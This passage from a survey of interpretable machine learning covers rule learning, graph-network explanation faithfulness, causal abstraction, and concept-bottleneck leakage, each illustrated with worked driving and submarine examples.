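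The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online whose first scores were close to average. Half practised with correct and incorrect moves, and the other half also saw rule-based explanations in words and pictures. The explanations helped in positions that took two moves to win (*p* = 0.028) but made no difference in one-move positions. In three-move positions, people did worse after seeing the explanations (*p* = 0.005).

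Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window", which has two conditions. The first is that the rules must not be too complex to learn. They measure this by the number of programs that a learner might have to consider,

$$m^n\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

where *m* is the number of permitted rule patterns, *p* the number of predicates, *j* the maximum number of conditions in a rule and *n* the number of rules. With four patterns, two predicates and two conditions, a program of four rules gives about a million possibilities. The three-move strategy takes seven rules when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion. The second condition is that applying the rules must take less mental effort than solving the problem without them. The one-move rule fails this condition, because anyone who knows how the game is won will look for a winning move anyway.

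The evidence for the first condition is weak. Ai and colleagues estimated how many rules people could learn (two for the online group and four for students) from descriptions that participants in the same study wrote. None of the 86 descriptions of three-move positions covered every part of the strategy clearly and in the right order, so people had plausibly learned only part of it. A proper test would set the limit on the number of rules before collecting the results.

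Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, later tested whether language models could write better explanations of learned rules. They taught people to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that would split the suspected parts most evenly. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned by themselves, 62 read explanations by language models and 42 read short explanations by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly, either on circuits or on two related tasks. Among the 56 people who did well in their first trial, those with the experts' explanations did better on circuits, but this analysis was exploratory. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations for the study, had judged the longer machine-written explanations better than simple templates from earlier studies in which people did learn. Such ratings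 are no substitute for a test with people.

### Rules for what an action changes

*Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming* (Xu and Fekri, 2021) applies rule learning to an agent with two levels. A simulated robot has to reach a target room on a map of 16 rooms, some behind coloured locks. The upper level chooses the next room, and the lower level learns the movements that take the robot there. The rules form a symbolic transition model, which describes what has to be true for a choice to succeed and what changes afterwards.

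The learner starts with the most general rule, that the robot reaches any room it tries to enter, and corrects it as follows:

1. The robot tries to go to a room and fails. The learner adds a condition, such as that a corridor must connect the two rooms.
2. The robot gets through a locked door with the right key, which the corrected rule doesn't predict. The learner adds a second rule for this case.

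The second rule was

$$ReachRoom(Y) \leftarrow CurAct(X,Y),\; Lock(X,Y,C),\; hasKeyColor(C)$$

*CurAct* means the robot is in room X and intends to go to room Y. With 16 rooms and two colours, this one rule covers 480 combinations (16 × 15 × 2). The rule also applies to new maps, and the learned rules helped the robot learn faster on two maps with more rooms and locks. On the training map, the robot needed about 40 per cent less experience than an ordinary hierarchical agent and 30 per cent less than an earlier symbolic one.

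Xu and Fekri consider the upper level interpretable because people can read logical rules. But these rules describe the rooms and keys, while the robot chooses what to do by comparing learned estimates of future reward. A person can read that a red key opens a red lock without learning why the robot went for the green key first. The published rules also omit that the robot can hold only one key at a time, so someone planning a route from them might expect it to carry both keys at once.

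The method also depends on human preparation. Experts supplied predicates such as *Lock*, and the robot received their truth values from the simulation. Xu and Fekri did not test whether people understood the rules.

### Which neighbours mattered?

When rules are not available, researchers often try to explain a graph network after training. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) describes one method, which looks for a small part of the graph that carries a lot of information about the network's output. If *S* is the selected part, *K* its maximum size and *Y* the output, the aim is

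$$\max_{|S| \le K} \; I(Y;S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid S)$$

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output, and *H*(*Y* | *S*) is the uncertainty that remains when the network has only *S*. Suppose a network predicts whether a driver will brake, and the explanation may include only one other vehicle. With only the lorry ahead, the network gives braking a probability of 90 per cent, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. With only the car behind, it gives 50 per cent, which leaves 1 bit. The explainer selects the lorry because it leaves less uncertainty. It can also select features, such as the lorry's speed, but a person reading the explanation still doesn't know how the network combines them.

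Some newer networks produce the explanation themselves. One component, the extractor *e*, selects part of the graph *G*, and another, the classifier *g*, makes the prediction from that part alone:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

The explanation can still be unfaithful, even though the classifier receives nothing else, as Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*. In their example, the task is to say whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the task. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node if not. The classifier only has to recognise violet or green. The network is always right, but its explanation contains only the green or violet node and leaves out the red and blue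 nodes that determined the answer.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that several popular designs can reach the best possible accuracy in this way, and find that such explanations can arise in ordinary training. People can also deliberately train a network to give them, usually with little loss of accuracy.

Tests of faithfulness often miss the problem. One common test deletes everything outside the explanation and checks whether the prediction stays the same. In the example, deleting all the red and blue nodes leaves a tie at zero. The extractor selects green when there is such a tie, so a green explanation passes. Another test replaces the rest of the graph with the rest of a different graph. The table shows how many misleading explanations each test rejected across three network designs. The last column is a new test by Azzolin and colleagues that combines several kinds of change.

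| Graphs | Delete the rest | Replace the rest | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12–32% | 0–3% | 48–49% |
| Handwritten digits | 65–93% | 99% | 100% |
| Molecules | 21–70% | 99% | 94–97% |
| Sentences | 8–51% | 7–14% | 49–62% |

The combined test is more dependable, but it still accepted about half of the misleading explanations for coloured nodes. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) had already found that an explanation can be highly faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another. A claim that a graph explanation is faithful therefore means little without the name of the test.

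An explanation that includes only relevant nodes can still leave out the rule the network follows. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) examines explanations that show a small part of the graph that is enough for the network to make the same prediction. Suppose one network predicts that a driver will brake if *any* nearby vehicle is braking, and another predicts it only if *all* of them are. When all the vehicles are braking, or none are, each network would make the same prediction from a single vehicle. The two networks therefore get the same explanations whenever they agree, although they follow different rules.

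### Relations as named concepts

A relational concept bottleneck makes the rule part of the model. *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) adds concepts that involve several individuals, such as "Homer is Bart's parent". Ordinary concept bottlenecks handle one individual at a time, so they can only represent concepts such as "Homer is a US citizen".

In one of their examples, the model has to decide whether Abe is Bart's grandparent. The designer provides a template in which the answer may depend on whether Abe is a parent of some person *u* and whether *u* is a parent of Bart. A neural network scores each possible parent relation from 0 to 1. The model then tries each person as *u*. If it takes the lower of the two scores each time, the results might be as follows.

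| Person tried as *u* | Abe is a parent of *u* | *u* is a parent of Bart | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Homer | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Bart | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Lisa | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The model's answer is the highest of these results, 0.90. Taking the maximum has the clear logical meaning that at least one suitable person exists, and the table shows that this person is Homer. A graph network that added up messages from all four people would not separate them like this. However, the network that scores the parent relations is still opaque, and a concept's score can carry information that doesn't belong to that concept.

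Barbiero and colleagues tested a version that learns its rules within the templates. In one task, the model had to identify the winner of rock-paper-scissors from pictures of hands. It scored 98.8, where guessing gives 50. Ordinary concept bottlenecks scored between 53 and 64, because a player's own hand doesn't determine who wins. On five standard tasks involving citations between papers and the locations of countries, the relational version either beat an opaque relational network or came within 1.5 points of it.

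Most of the published rules make sense. For example, a player wins with paper if another player has rock. But one rule for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with stacked discs, requires one disc to be both larger and smaller than another. No real tower could satisfy this rule, so it could apply only if the neural network had misjudged the discs. A reader can find this mistake in seconds, but a mistake in the weights of a graph network would be much harder to find.

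The templates limit what the model can learn, since it can't use a relation that the designer left out. They also need far more computation when there are many individuals. In a population of 1,000, a template with two unknown people has a million combinations to try for each answer.

### Individuals within groups

Statistical models of groups are readable in another way. A multilevel regression describes each individual and the population together. The earlier formula for overtaking thresholds, $h_j = \mu + u_j$, is the upper level of such a model. If $y_{ij}$ is the gap at driver *j*'s *i*th overtaking manoeuvre, the lower level is

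$$y_{ij} = h_j + e_{ij}$$

The term $e_{ij}$ is the variation from one manoeuvre to the next, with standard deviation σ. The drivers' departures $u_j$ from the population average μ have standard deviation τ. Modellers usually assume that both terms follow normal distributions.

Suppose a driver has overtaken four times, at an average gap of 1.4 seconds, while the population average is 2.0. Using 1.4 as the driver's threshold would rely too much on four observations, and using 2.0 would ignore them. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two:

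$$\hat{h}_j = w_j\,\bar{y}_j + (1 - w_j)\,\mu, \qquad w_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_j}$$

$\bar{y}_j$ is the driver's own average and $n_j$ is the number of observations. If τ is 0.3 seconds and σ is 0.6, the weight for four observations is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36/4) = 0.5, so the estimate is 1.7 seconds. With one observation at 1.4 seconds, the weight would be 0.2 and the estimate 1.88. With 36 observations, the weight would be 0.9 and the estimate 1.46.

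| Parameter | Describes | How to read it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Population | The average threshold is 2.0 seconds |
| τ | Population | Drivers differ, and about 95 per cent have thresholds between 1.4 and 2.6 seconds |
| $u_j$ | One driver | This driver's estimated threshold is 0.3 seconds below average |
| σ | Single manoeuvres | The same driver's gaps typically vary by about 0.6 seconds |

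Every parameter has a plain meaning, but an individual's estimate is easy to misread because it also depends on everyone else's data. Suppose a second driver has overtaken 36 times with an average gap of 1.6 seconds. Their estimate is 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.64 seconds. This is lower than the first driver's 1.7, so the second driver appears bolder, although the first left shorter gaps on average. An insurer who ranked drivers by these estimates would need to know how many observations each is based on.

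The population parameters can mislead as well. If half the drivers have thresholds near 1.4 seconds and the other half near 2.6, the average of 2.0 describes hardly anyone. Researchers can also add a feature of the driver to the upper level, for example

$$h_j = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \times \text{years of experience}_j + u_j$$

If γ₁ is −0.02, drivers with ten more years of experience have thresholds 0.2 seconds lower on average. This compares different people, so it doesn't show that a particular driver will leave shorter gaps after ten more years. Older generations may have learned to drive differently.

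This model also treats drivers as independent once it has accounted for the population average. If three cars overtake together because the second and third are each following the car in front, the model records three drivers with short gaps and may give all of them low thresholds. A reader would need a model that includes the relation "is following" to find out that two of the drivers were copying the first.

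## When can an opaque level be left out of the explanation?

An explanation of a car's lane changes by its written rules leaves out the network that steers. The explanation is incomplete, but it can still be true if nothing in the steering network would change what the rules predict. Simon's nearly decomposable systems come close to meeting this condition, because their parts affect one another mainly through averages. He and colleagues argue that accounts of a system at different levels should be consistent, and the theory of causal abstraction specifies what consistency requires.

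### Two routes to the same result

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare a detailed low-level model *L*, such as a neural network, with a simpler high-level model *H*, such as a set of rules. Two translations connect them. The map τ turns a complete state of the network into values of the high-level variables. The map ω turns an intervention on the network, such as forcing two neurons to fixed values, into an intervention on the high-level variables. The high-level model is an exact account of the network if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

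$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

A researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and then run the high-level model. Both routes must give the same result.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small example. A network receives two pairs of numbers, each number being 0 or 1. It should answer "yes" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, and "no" otherwise. Two of its neurons compare the first pair:

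$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$$

If the numbers are equal, both neurons are at 0. If not, one of them is at 1. The high-level variable "the first pair is equal" is therefore true exactly when $h_1 = h_2$. Two more neurons compare the second pair the same way.

Suppose the inputs are 1, 1 and 0, 0, so the answer is "yes". If a researcher forces $h_1$ to 1, the network's answer changes to "no". In the high-level model, the same intervention makes "the first pair is equal" false. The second pair is still equal, so the high-level model's answer is also "no". The two models give the same answer under every intervention of this kind, and a person can reason about the two comparisons without thinking about neurons.

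Any grouping of this kind combines up to three operations. The table applies them to a driver model.

| Operation | Example | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore a variable | Leave out the temperature of the tyres | Cold tyres make the car slide |
| Merge several variables | Replace four wheel speeds with one speed for the car | One wheel locks |
| Merge several values | Call every gap under two seconds "close" | The car brakes at 0.3 seconds but not at 1.9 |

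Leaving out detail can even improve an explanation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues repeat a philosopher's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

Interventions matter because an explanation can fit all the data and still be false. Suppose a network makes a submarine surface when an enemy is near, but people summarise it with the rule "surface if oxygen is low". The rule fits every recorded game because oxygen happened to be low exactly when an enemy was near.

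| Oxygen | Enemy | In the data? | Action under the rule | Network's action | Is the rule right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Near | Yes | Surface | Surface | Yes |
| High | Far | Yes | Stay down | Stay down | Yes |
| Low | Far | No | Surface | Stay down | No |
| High | Near | No | Stay down | Surface | No |

The rule is right in both observed cases but wrong in the other two possible cases. A researcher can expose the mistake by starting from the first case, refilling the oxygen and leaving the enemy where it is. According to the rule, the submarine should now stay down, but the network makes it surface.

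Researchers often test a high-level model of a network with interchange interventions. They run the network on a "source" input and record the activity of some neurons, then run it on a "base" input with those neurons set to the recorded values. They make the matching swap in the high-level model and compare the outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the outputs agree.

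This test would miss the mistake about oxygen if all the inputs came from the recorded games. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 when an enemy is near and 0 otherwise. In the recordings, it also outputs 1 exactly when oxygen is low, so a researcher might label it "oxygen is low". Copying a 0 from a safe situation into a dangerous one makes the submarine stay down, as the mislabelled rule predicts. Every such swap matches the rule's prediction, so the accuracy is 100 per cent. Only an input where an enemy is near but oxygen is not low, or the reverse, can show that the label is wrong.

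### Accounts that are nearly true

Few summaries of a real network are exact. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues measure how close a summary comes by choosing a measure of similarity between the network's and the summary's results, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic, such as the average, that combines the comparisons into one number. Interchange intervention accuracy is one measure of this kind. It becomes ordinary predictive accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input.

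The probabilities assigned to the cases can greatly change a rule's average accuracy. If the four submarine cases are equally likely, the oxygen rule is right 50 per cent of the time. If the two unobserved cases each have a probability of 1 per cent, the rule is right 98 per cent of the time, even though the network still ignores oxygen. Some researchers use the worst case instead of the average, which would reveal the problem under either set of probabilities.

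### What a bad summary costs

An agent's upper level can also plan with approximations. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) study agents that treat nearly identical situations as the same. They prove a limit on how far such an agent's behaviour can fall short of the best possible, for four ways of deciding what counts as nearly identical.

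A skill needs a summary as well, covering where it is likely to take the agent and how much reward it will earn. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measures the errors in both by their largest size in any situation, and shows that small errors lead to a limited loss. An explicit bound appears in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), for an agent that uses skills to carry out a plan made in a simplified model:

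$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\,|\bar{S}|\,(\varepsilon + \gamma\nu)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $|\bar{S}|$ is the number of states in the simplified model, such as rooms on a map, and ε and ν measure two kinds of mismatch between that model and the real task. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The bound comes from two steps. Using one skill from the plan can cost at most

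$$\delta = \frac{2\,|\bar{S}|\,(\varepsilon + \gamma\nu)}{1-\gamma}$$

The agent may incur this loss again each time it chooses a skill, and the discounted total δ + γδ + γ²δ + … equals δ/(1 − γ).

With 16 rooms, a discount factor γ of 0.95, ε at 0.001 and ν at 0, the loss is at most 12.8. If each step earns between 0 and 1, even a perfect agent can't collect more than 20, so the guarantee is weak despite the small mismatch. The actual loss may be far lower. The formula is more useful for showing what makes a summary risky, such as a long horizon (γ close to 1). Skills that last many steps can help. *Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (2021) derives a better bound for them than for single actions, because the agent discounts whatever follows a long skill more heavily.

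A simpler calculation shows how errors add up. Suppose each call to a skill has a 2 per cent chance of ending differently from its summary, and the failures are independent. The chance that a plan of 20 calls runs exactly as described is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

For the whole plan to run as described 95 per cent of the time, each skill could fail in only about 0.26 per cent of calls.

Failures may not be independent. On an icy road, one bad lane change makes another more likely. *Efficient Planning under Uncertainty with Macro-actions* (2014) uses the fact that, whether or not failures are independent, the chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the separate chances. For 20 calls that each have a 2 per cent chance of failing, that limit is 40 per cent. If all 20 calls always succeed or fail together, only 2 per cent of plans go wrong.

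These figures apply to a forecast of the whole plan. A rule such as "surface if oxygen is low" can still correctly explain why the agent chose to surface, even if the surfacing skill then fails. The agent may also recover if the upper level chooses again after each failure. It is therefore safer to leave out the skills when explaining why the agent chose its current skill than when predicting where it will be 20 skills later.

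### Can any network match any algorithm?

Each neuron in the small equality network has a clear role, which is unusual. Trained networks tend to spread each variable over many neurons, so researchers first describe a layer's activity in new coordinates. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that a trained network for the equality task matched the two-comparison algorithm only after they rotated the coordinates. Researchers usually learn this change of coordinates, called an "alignment map", by adjusting it until swaps in the network have the effects that the high-level model predicts.

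This procedure could find a match that says more about the map than about the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be as complicated as necessary, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
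- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition makes the result less surprising. If every input leaves a distinct state, a complicated map can act as a look-up table and perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. It can identify the input from the state, work out the algorithm's variables, and turn the result of a swap into a state that produces the required answer.

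Sutter and colleagues also showed the problem in language models that had to complete a sentence. The sentence might introduce Juana and Kristi and end with Kristi giving a mango to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second and then picks the other person. With a complicated map, this algorithm matched models with random weights in 100 per cent of swaps, although untrained models can't do the task. A linear map, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of neurons, came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training.

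Complicated maps can find structure that isn't there. Allowing only linear maps would reduce this risk, but a network may store some information in a form that linear maps can't find. Researchers would then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this trade-off the non-linear representation dilemma.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem in philosophy. They argued that if people may freely choose how to map an object's physical states to a program's states, the claim that the object runs the program becomes trivial. In response, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever a suitable map exists, because the map lets people control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour well. A good explanation should also predict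 what happens in new cases.

One example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If the child compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces in one pair. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was wrong or too general.

Some evidence suggests that this test works. Sutter and colleagues' map succeeded on unseen sentences with names from its training set, but the match was poor when the names were new, so the test cases need to differ in kind from the training cases. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used variables inside language models to predict whether the models' answers would be correct. On unfamiliar kinds of input, variables with a causal role in producing the answers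 predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to their causal role.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting researchers to linear maps doesn't remove the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined in *Parasite Features* how the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. In 27 + 64 = 91, the last digits add up to 11, so a person would carry a one. In 18 + 11 = 29, there is nothing to carry. If the model has a "carry" variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps worked with a linear map slightly more flexible than a rotation.

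A simplified calculation shows how this can happen without a real carry variable. Suppose the model's state contains two unrelated numbers. The first, *d*, is +1 for sums with a carry and −1 for sums without one, but the model doesn't use it. The second, *s*, shifts the answer up or down. A linear map can replace *s* with

$$v = s - 5d$$

When researchers swap *d*, keep *v* and convert back to the original numbers, *s* changes by

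$$5\,(d_{\text{source}} - d_{\text{base}}) = 5\,(-1 - 1) = -10$$

The answer falls from 91 to 81, but only because the map connected the two numbers.

The researchers then removed the part of the model's state that the map had identified. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, which is strong evidence that the model hardly needed that part to add, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. In another test, the researchers found a map that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, as if "the woman" took "are", though no competent model of English follows that rule.

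Interventions can rule out an account but can't prove it correct. To reduce the risk of accepting a wrong account, researchers can remove the supposed variable as well as swap it, and check whether ordinary behaviour gets worse.

### Several explanations for one network

Even without misleading maps, the evidence may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to do this with simpler logical steps, including:

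$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B)$$
$$(A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

The network was small enough for the researchers to check every part. They first looked for sub-networks that could do the task alone and found 85. On average, the activity of each sub-network's neurons fitted about 536 different interpretations as a sequence of logical steps. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, with a total of 159 different mappings to the network.

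Of the further networks, which varied in size, fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one such mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of its sub-networks. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, up to four, perhaps because less of the network was free for alternatives. Looking for the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either.

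These networks are tiny, and large ones cannot be searched completely. But the researchers found 3,209 working sub-networks in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Ma, Liang and Li designed the identifiable version of their blocks to prevent ties between different readings of a readable model, but the usual tests for explanations of opaque networks do not rule out such ties.

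Whether this matters depends on what people want from the explanation. Suppose a car sounds an alarm when exactly one of its two sensors detects an obstacle. Both formulas above predict the alarm correctly, and if both match the network under interventions, an engineer can use either to control the network. Similarly, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

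An engineer who wants to repair a particular part of the network needs more than this. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between two levels under interventions doesn't by itself show where the lower level represents each high-level variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that even a fixed network and a fixed high-level model can have several maps between them. Retraining can also make one of two equally good explanations fail. If it changes how the alarm network responds when both sensors detect something, one formula may still describe the network's steps while the other no longer does, so the engineer would have to test both again.

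## Does the readable level report what the model really does?

A readable level helps people only if its labels mean what they appear to mean. A number labelled "the lane is clear" may also depend on something else, and a skill labelled "rescue" may perform a different task. The readable level then looks like an explanation but misdescribes what the model does. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this problem, so researchers have developed other tests for it.

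### Hidden signals in concept scores

A concept bottleneck has two parts. An encoder *g* turns the input *x* into a score for each named concept, and a "head" *f* calculates the output from those scores:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include "black wings" and the output might be the species. If a concept's score is wrong, a person can replace it with the correct value and have the head recalculate the output. Researchers call this an intervention.

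Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train such a model. In independent training, the head learns from the true concepts and never uses the encoder's scores. In sequential training, the encoder learns the concepts and the head then learns from its scores. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

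$$\lambda L_c + L_y$$

where $L_c$ measures errors in the concepts, $L_y$ measures errors in the output and λ sets how much the concepts count. If λ is small, training can distort the scores to improve the output.

Suppose a car's model has one concept, "the next lane is clear". The decision to change lanes should also depend on whether a fast car is approaching from behind, which the camera images show but the concept doesn't cover. Joint training could produce the scores below and a head that changes lanes when the score is above 0.85.

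| Next lane clear? | Fast car behind? | Score | Action | Action with the true concept (1 or 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1.0 | Change lanes | Change lanes |
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 | Stay | Change lanes |
| No | No | 0.0 | Stay | Stay |
| No | Yes | 0.0 | Stay | Stay |

A score of 0.7 means that the lane is clear and a fast car is coming, but a reader would take it to mean that the model is 70 per cent sure the lane is clear. If scores above 0.5 count as "clear", the concept is right in all four cases, and so is the action. But if a supervisor sees that the lane is clear and corrects 0.7 to 1, the car pulls out in front of the fast car.

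Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which the score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model classify a person as male. Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing what the score and the true concept reveal about the correct output:

$$\text{leakage} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}, y)}{H(y)} - \frac{I(c, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

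Here *I* is the amount by which the score or the concept reduces *H*(*y*), the uncertainty about the output. If the four cases above are equally likely, the true concept removes 38 per cent of the uncertainty and the score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62. A similar measure compares the information shared by two scores with the information shared by the two true concepts.

Parisini and colleagues then compared pairs of models that were almost equally accurate. They gave each model's head the true concepts and measured how far it fell short of a head trained on true concepts.

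| Data | Version | Concepts correct | Outputs correct | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table | Scores from 0 to 1 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| | Unrestricted scores | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| Flat shapes | λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| | λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3D shapes | λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| | λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

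The last model identified every concept and gave every answer correctly. But when its head received perfect concepts, only about a third of its answers were correct, so its answers must have depended on details of the scores that the concept names don't describe.

A good result on this test doesn't rule out leakage. In the lane example, accuracy falls from 100 to 75 per cent when the head is given the true concept. But no head could do better than 75 per cent from that concept alone, so the shortfall is zero despite the hidden signal.

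### What reduces leakage?

The simplest remedy is to train the parts independently and round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head. In the lane example, 0.7 becomes 1 and the hidden signal disappears. The car then ignores fast cars, so the designers have to add the missing concept. When Parisini and colleagues removed many concepts from a set of bird photographs, the best accuracy a head could reach from the true concepts fell from 100 to 84 per cent.

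Parisini and colleagues also found that missing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons between models without rounded scores. A head too simple for the task increased it in seven of nine. If designers who want every level to be readable insist on a head that only adds up weighted scores, the rest of the calculation may end up hidden in the scores. The researchers recommend training several heads on the true concepts before building the full model, starting with a simple one. If even complex heads do badly, the concepts are probably incomplete. If no more concepts are available, they advise against using a concept model for that task.

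*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that this is too strict, because real sets of concepts are usually incomplete. A model without the concept "scales" will have trouble recognising reptiles. Removing leakage makes it less accurate, and the remaining concepts still can't fully explain its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga would allow leakage if the output improves as people supply correct concepts, and he proposes training models to answer well when all their concepts have the true values.

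In the lane example, the signal about the fast car would then have to remain after the supervisor's correction, which it could if the model kept it in a separate, unnamed number. The car would stay in its lane, but the supervisor still couldn't read why. That would be enough for someone who wants to correct the model, but not for someone who wants to know its reasons. The model might also rely almost entirely on the unnamed numbers. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a list of numbers, stayed about as accurate on bird photographs after researchers had removed up to 90 per cent of the concepts.

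A low leakage score can be misleading for a similar reason. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores for four designs, each from one training run. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and a concept embedding model 0.098. The design with the lowest score, 0.002, predicts its answer from the image rather than from the concepts, so its concepts didn't explain the answer even though they contained almost no hidden information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, that the stability of their leakage estimates depended on the type of classifier they used to make them.

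### Concepts arranged in a tree

With enough concepts, a model can classify accurately even if their names are irrelevant, because each score reveals a little more about the image. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, try to limit this by giving the model only a few concepts at a time. They build their model as follows:

1. Use CLIP, a network that represents images and phrases in a common numerical form, to group similar classes into a tree.
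2. Have a language model suggest concepts, and keep the most useful ones for each branching point.
3. Train each branching point to choose a branch from the scores of its own concepts.

The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, apart from a correction factor for each class. If the probability is 0.98 that a photograph shows an animal, 0.90 that the animal is domesticated, and 0.80 that the domesticated animal is a cat, the product for "cat" is 0.71. The concepts for vehicles are on another branch. In one example, a model with a flat list of concepts used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" to recognise a cat, while the tree used features such as whisker pads and pointed ears.

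Wang and Paschke replaced the concepts with random phrases from a dictionary to test how much the names mattered. The table compares their tree with an earlier flat design.

| Images | Model | Accuracy, real concepts | Accuracy, random phrases | Real concepts used per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object | Flat | 90.9% | 89.2% | 58 |
| | Tree | 91.6% | 76.5% | 7 |
| 200 kinds of object | Flat | 69.9% | 68.8% | 369 |
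| | Tree | 70.8% | 64.9% | 92 |
| 200 species of bird | Flat | 65.1% | 52.2% | 358 |
| | Tree | 65.7% | 47.1% | 109 |

Real concepts improved the flat model's accuracy on the ten kinds of object by less than two points over random phrases, so its explanations would have been nearly worthless as reasons. The tree depended much more on suitable concepts, but it still reached 76.5 per cent accuracy with random phrases, where guessing gives 10. Its scores must therefore have carried information that the phrases did not describe. When every branching point received as many random phrases as the whole flat model, the tree's advantage disappeared. Real concepts could also mislead, as when the tree detected "orange streaks" on a kingfisher that had none.

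Other hierarchical designs have different aims. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) matches general concepts to general classes and detailed concepts to detailed classes. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends a person's correction of one concept to related concepts in the tree. This could prevent contradictions, such as a photograph with a high score for "dog" and a low one for "animal", but it wouldn't by itself stop either score from carrying a hidden signal.

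### How faithful is a surrogate?

A concept bottleneck is part of the model, while a surrogate is a separate model that imitates it. To fit a decision tree to a neural driver, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Let the network drive, and record each situation and the action it chose.
2. Find the yes-or-no question that best separates the actions.
3. Repeat this within each group until the groups are nearly uniform or the tree reaches its maximum size.
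4. Compare the tree's actions with the network's in situations that were not used to fit it.

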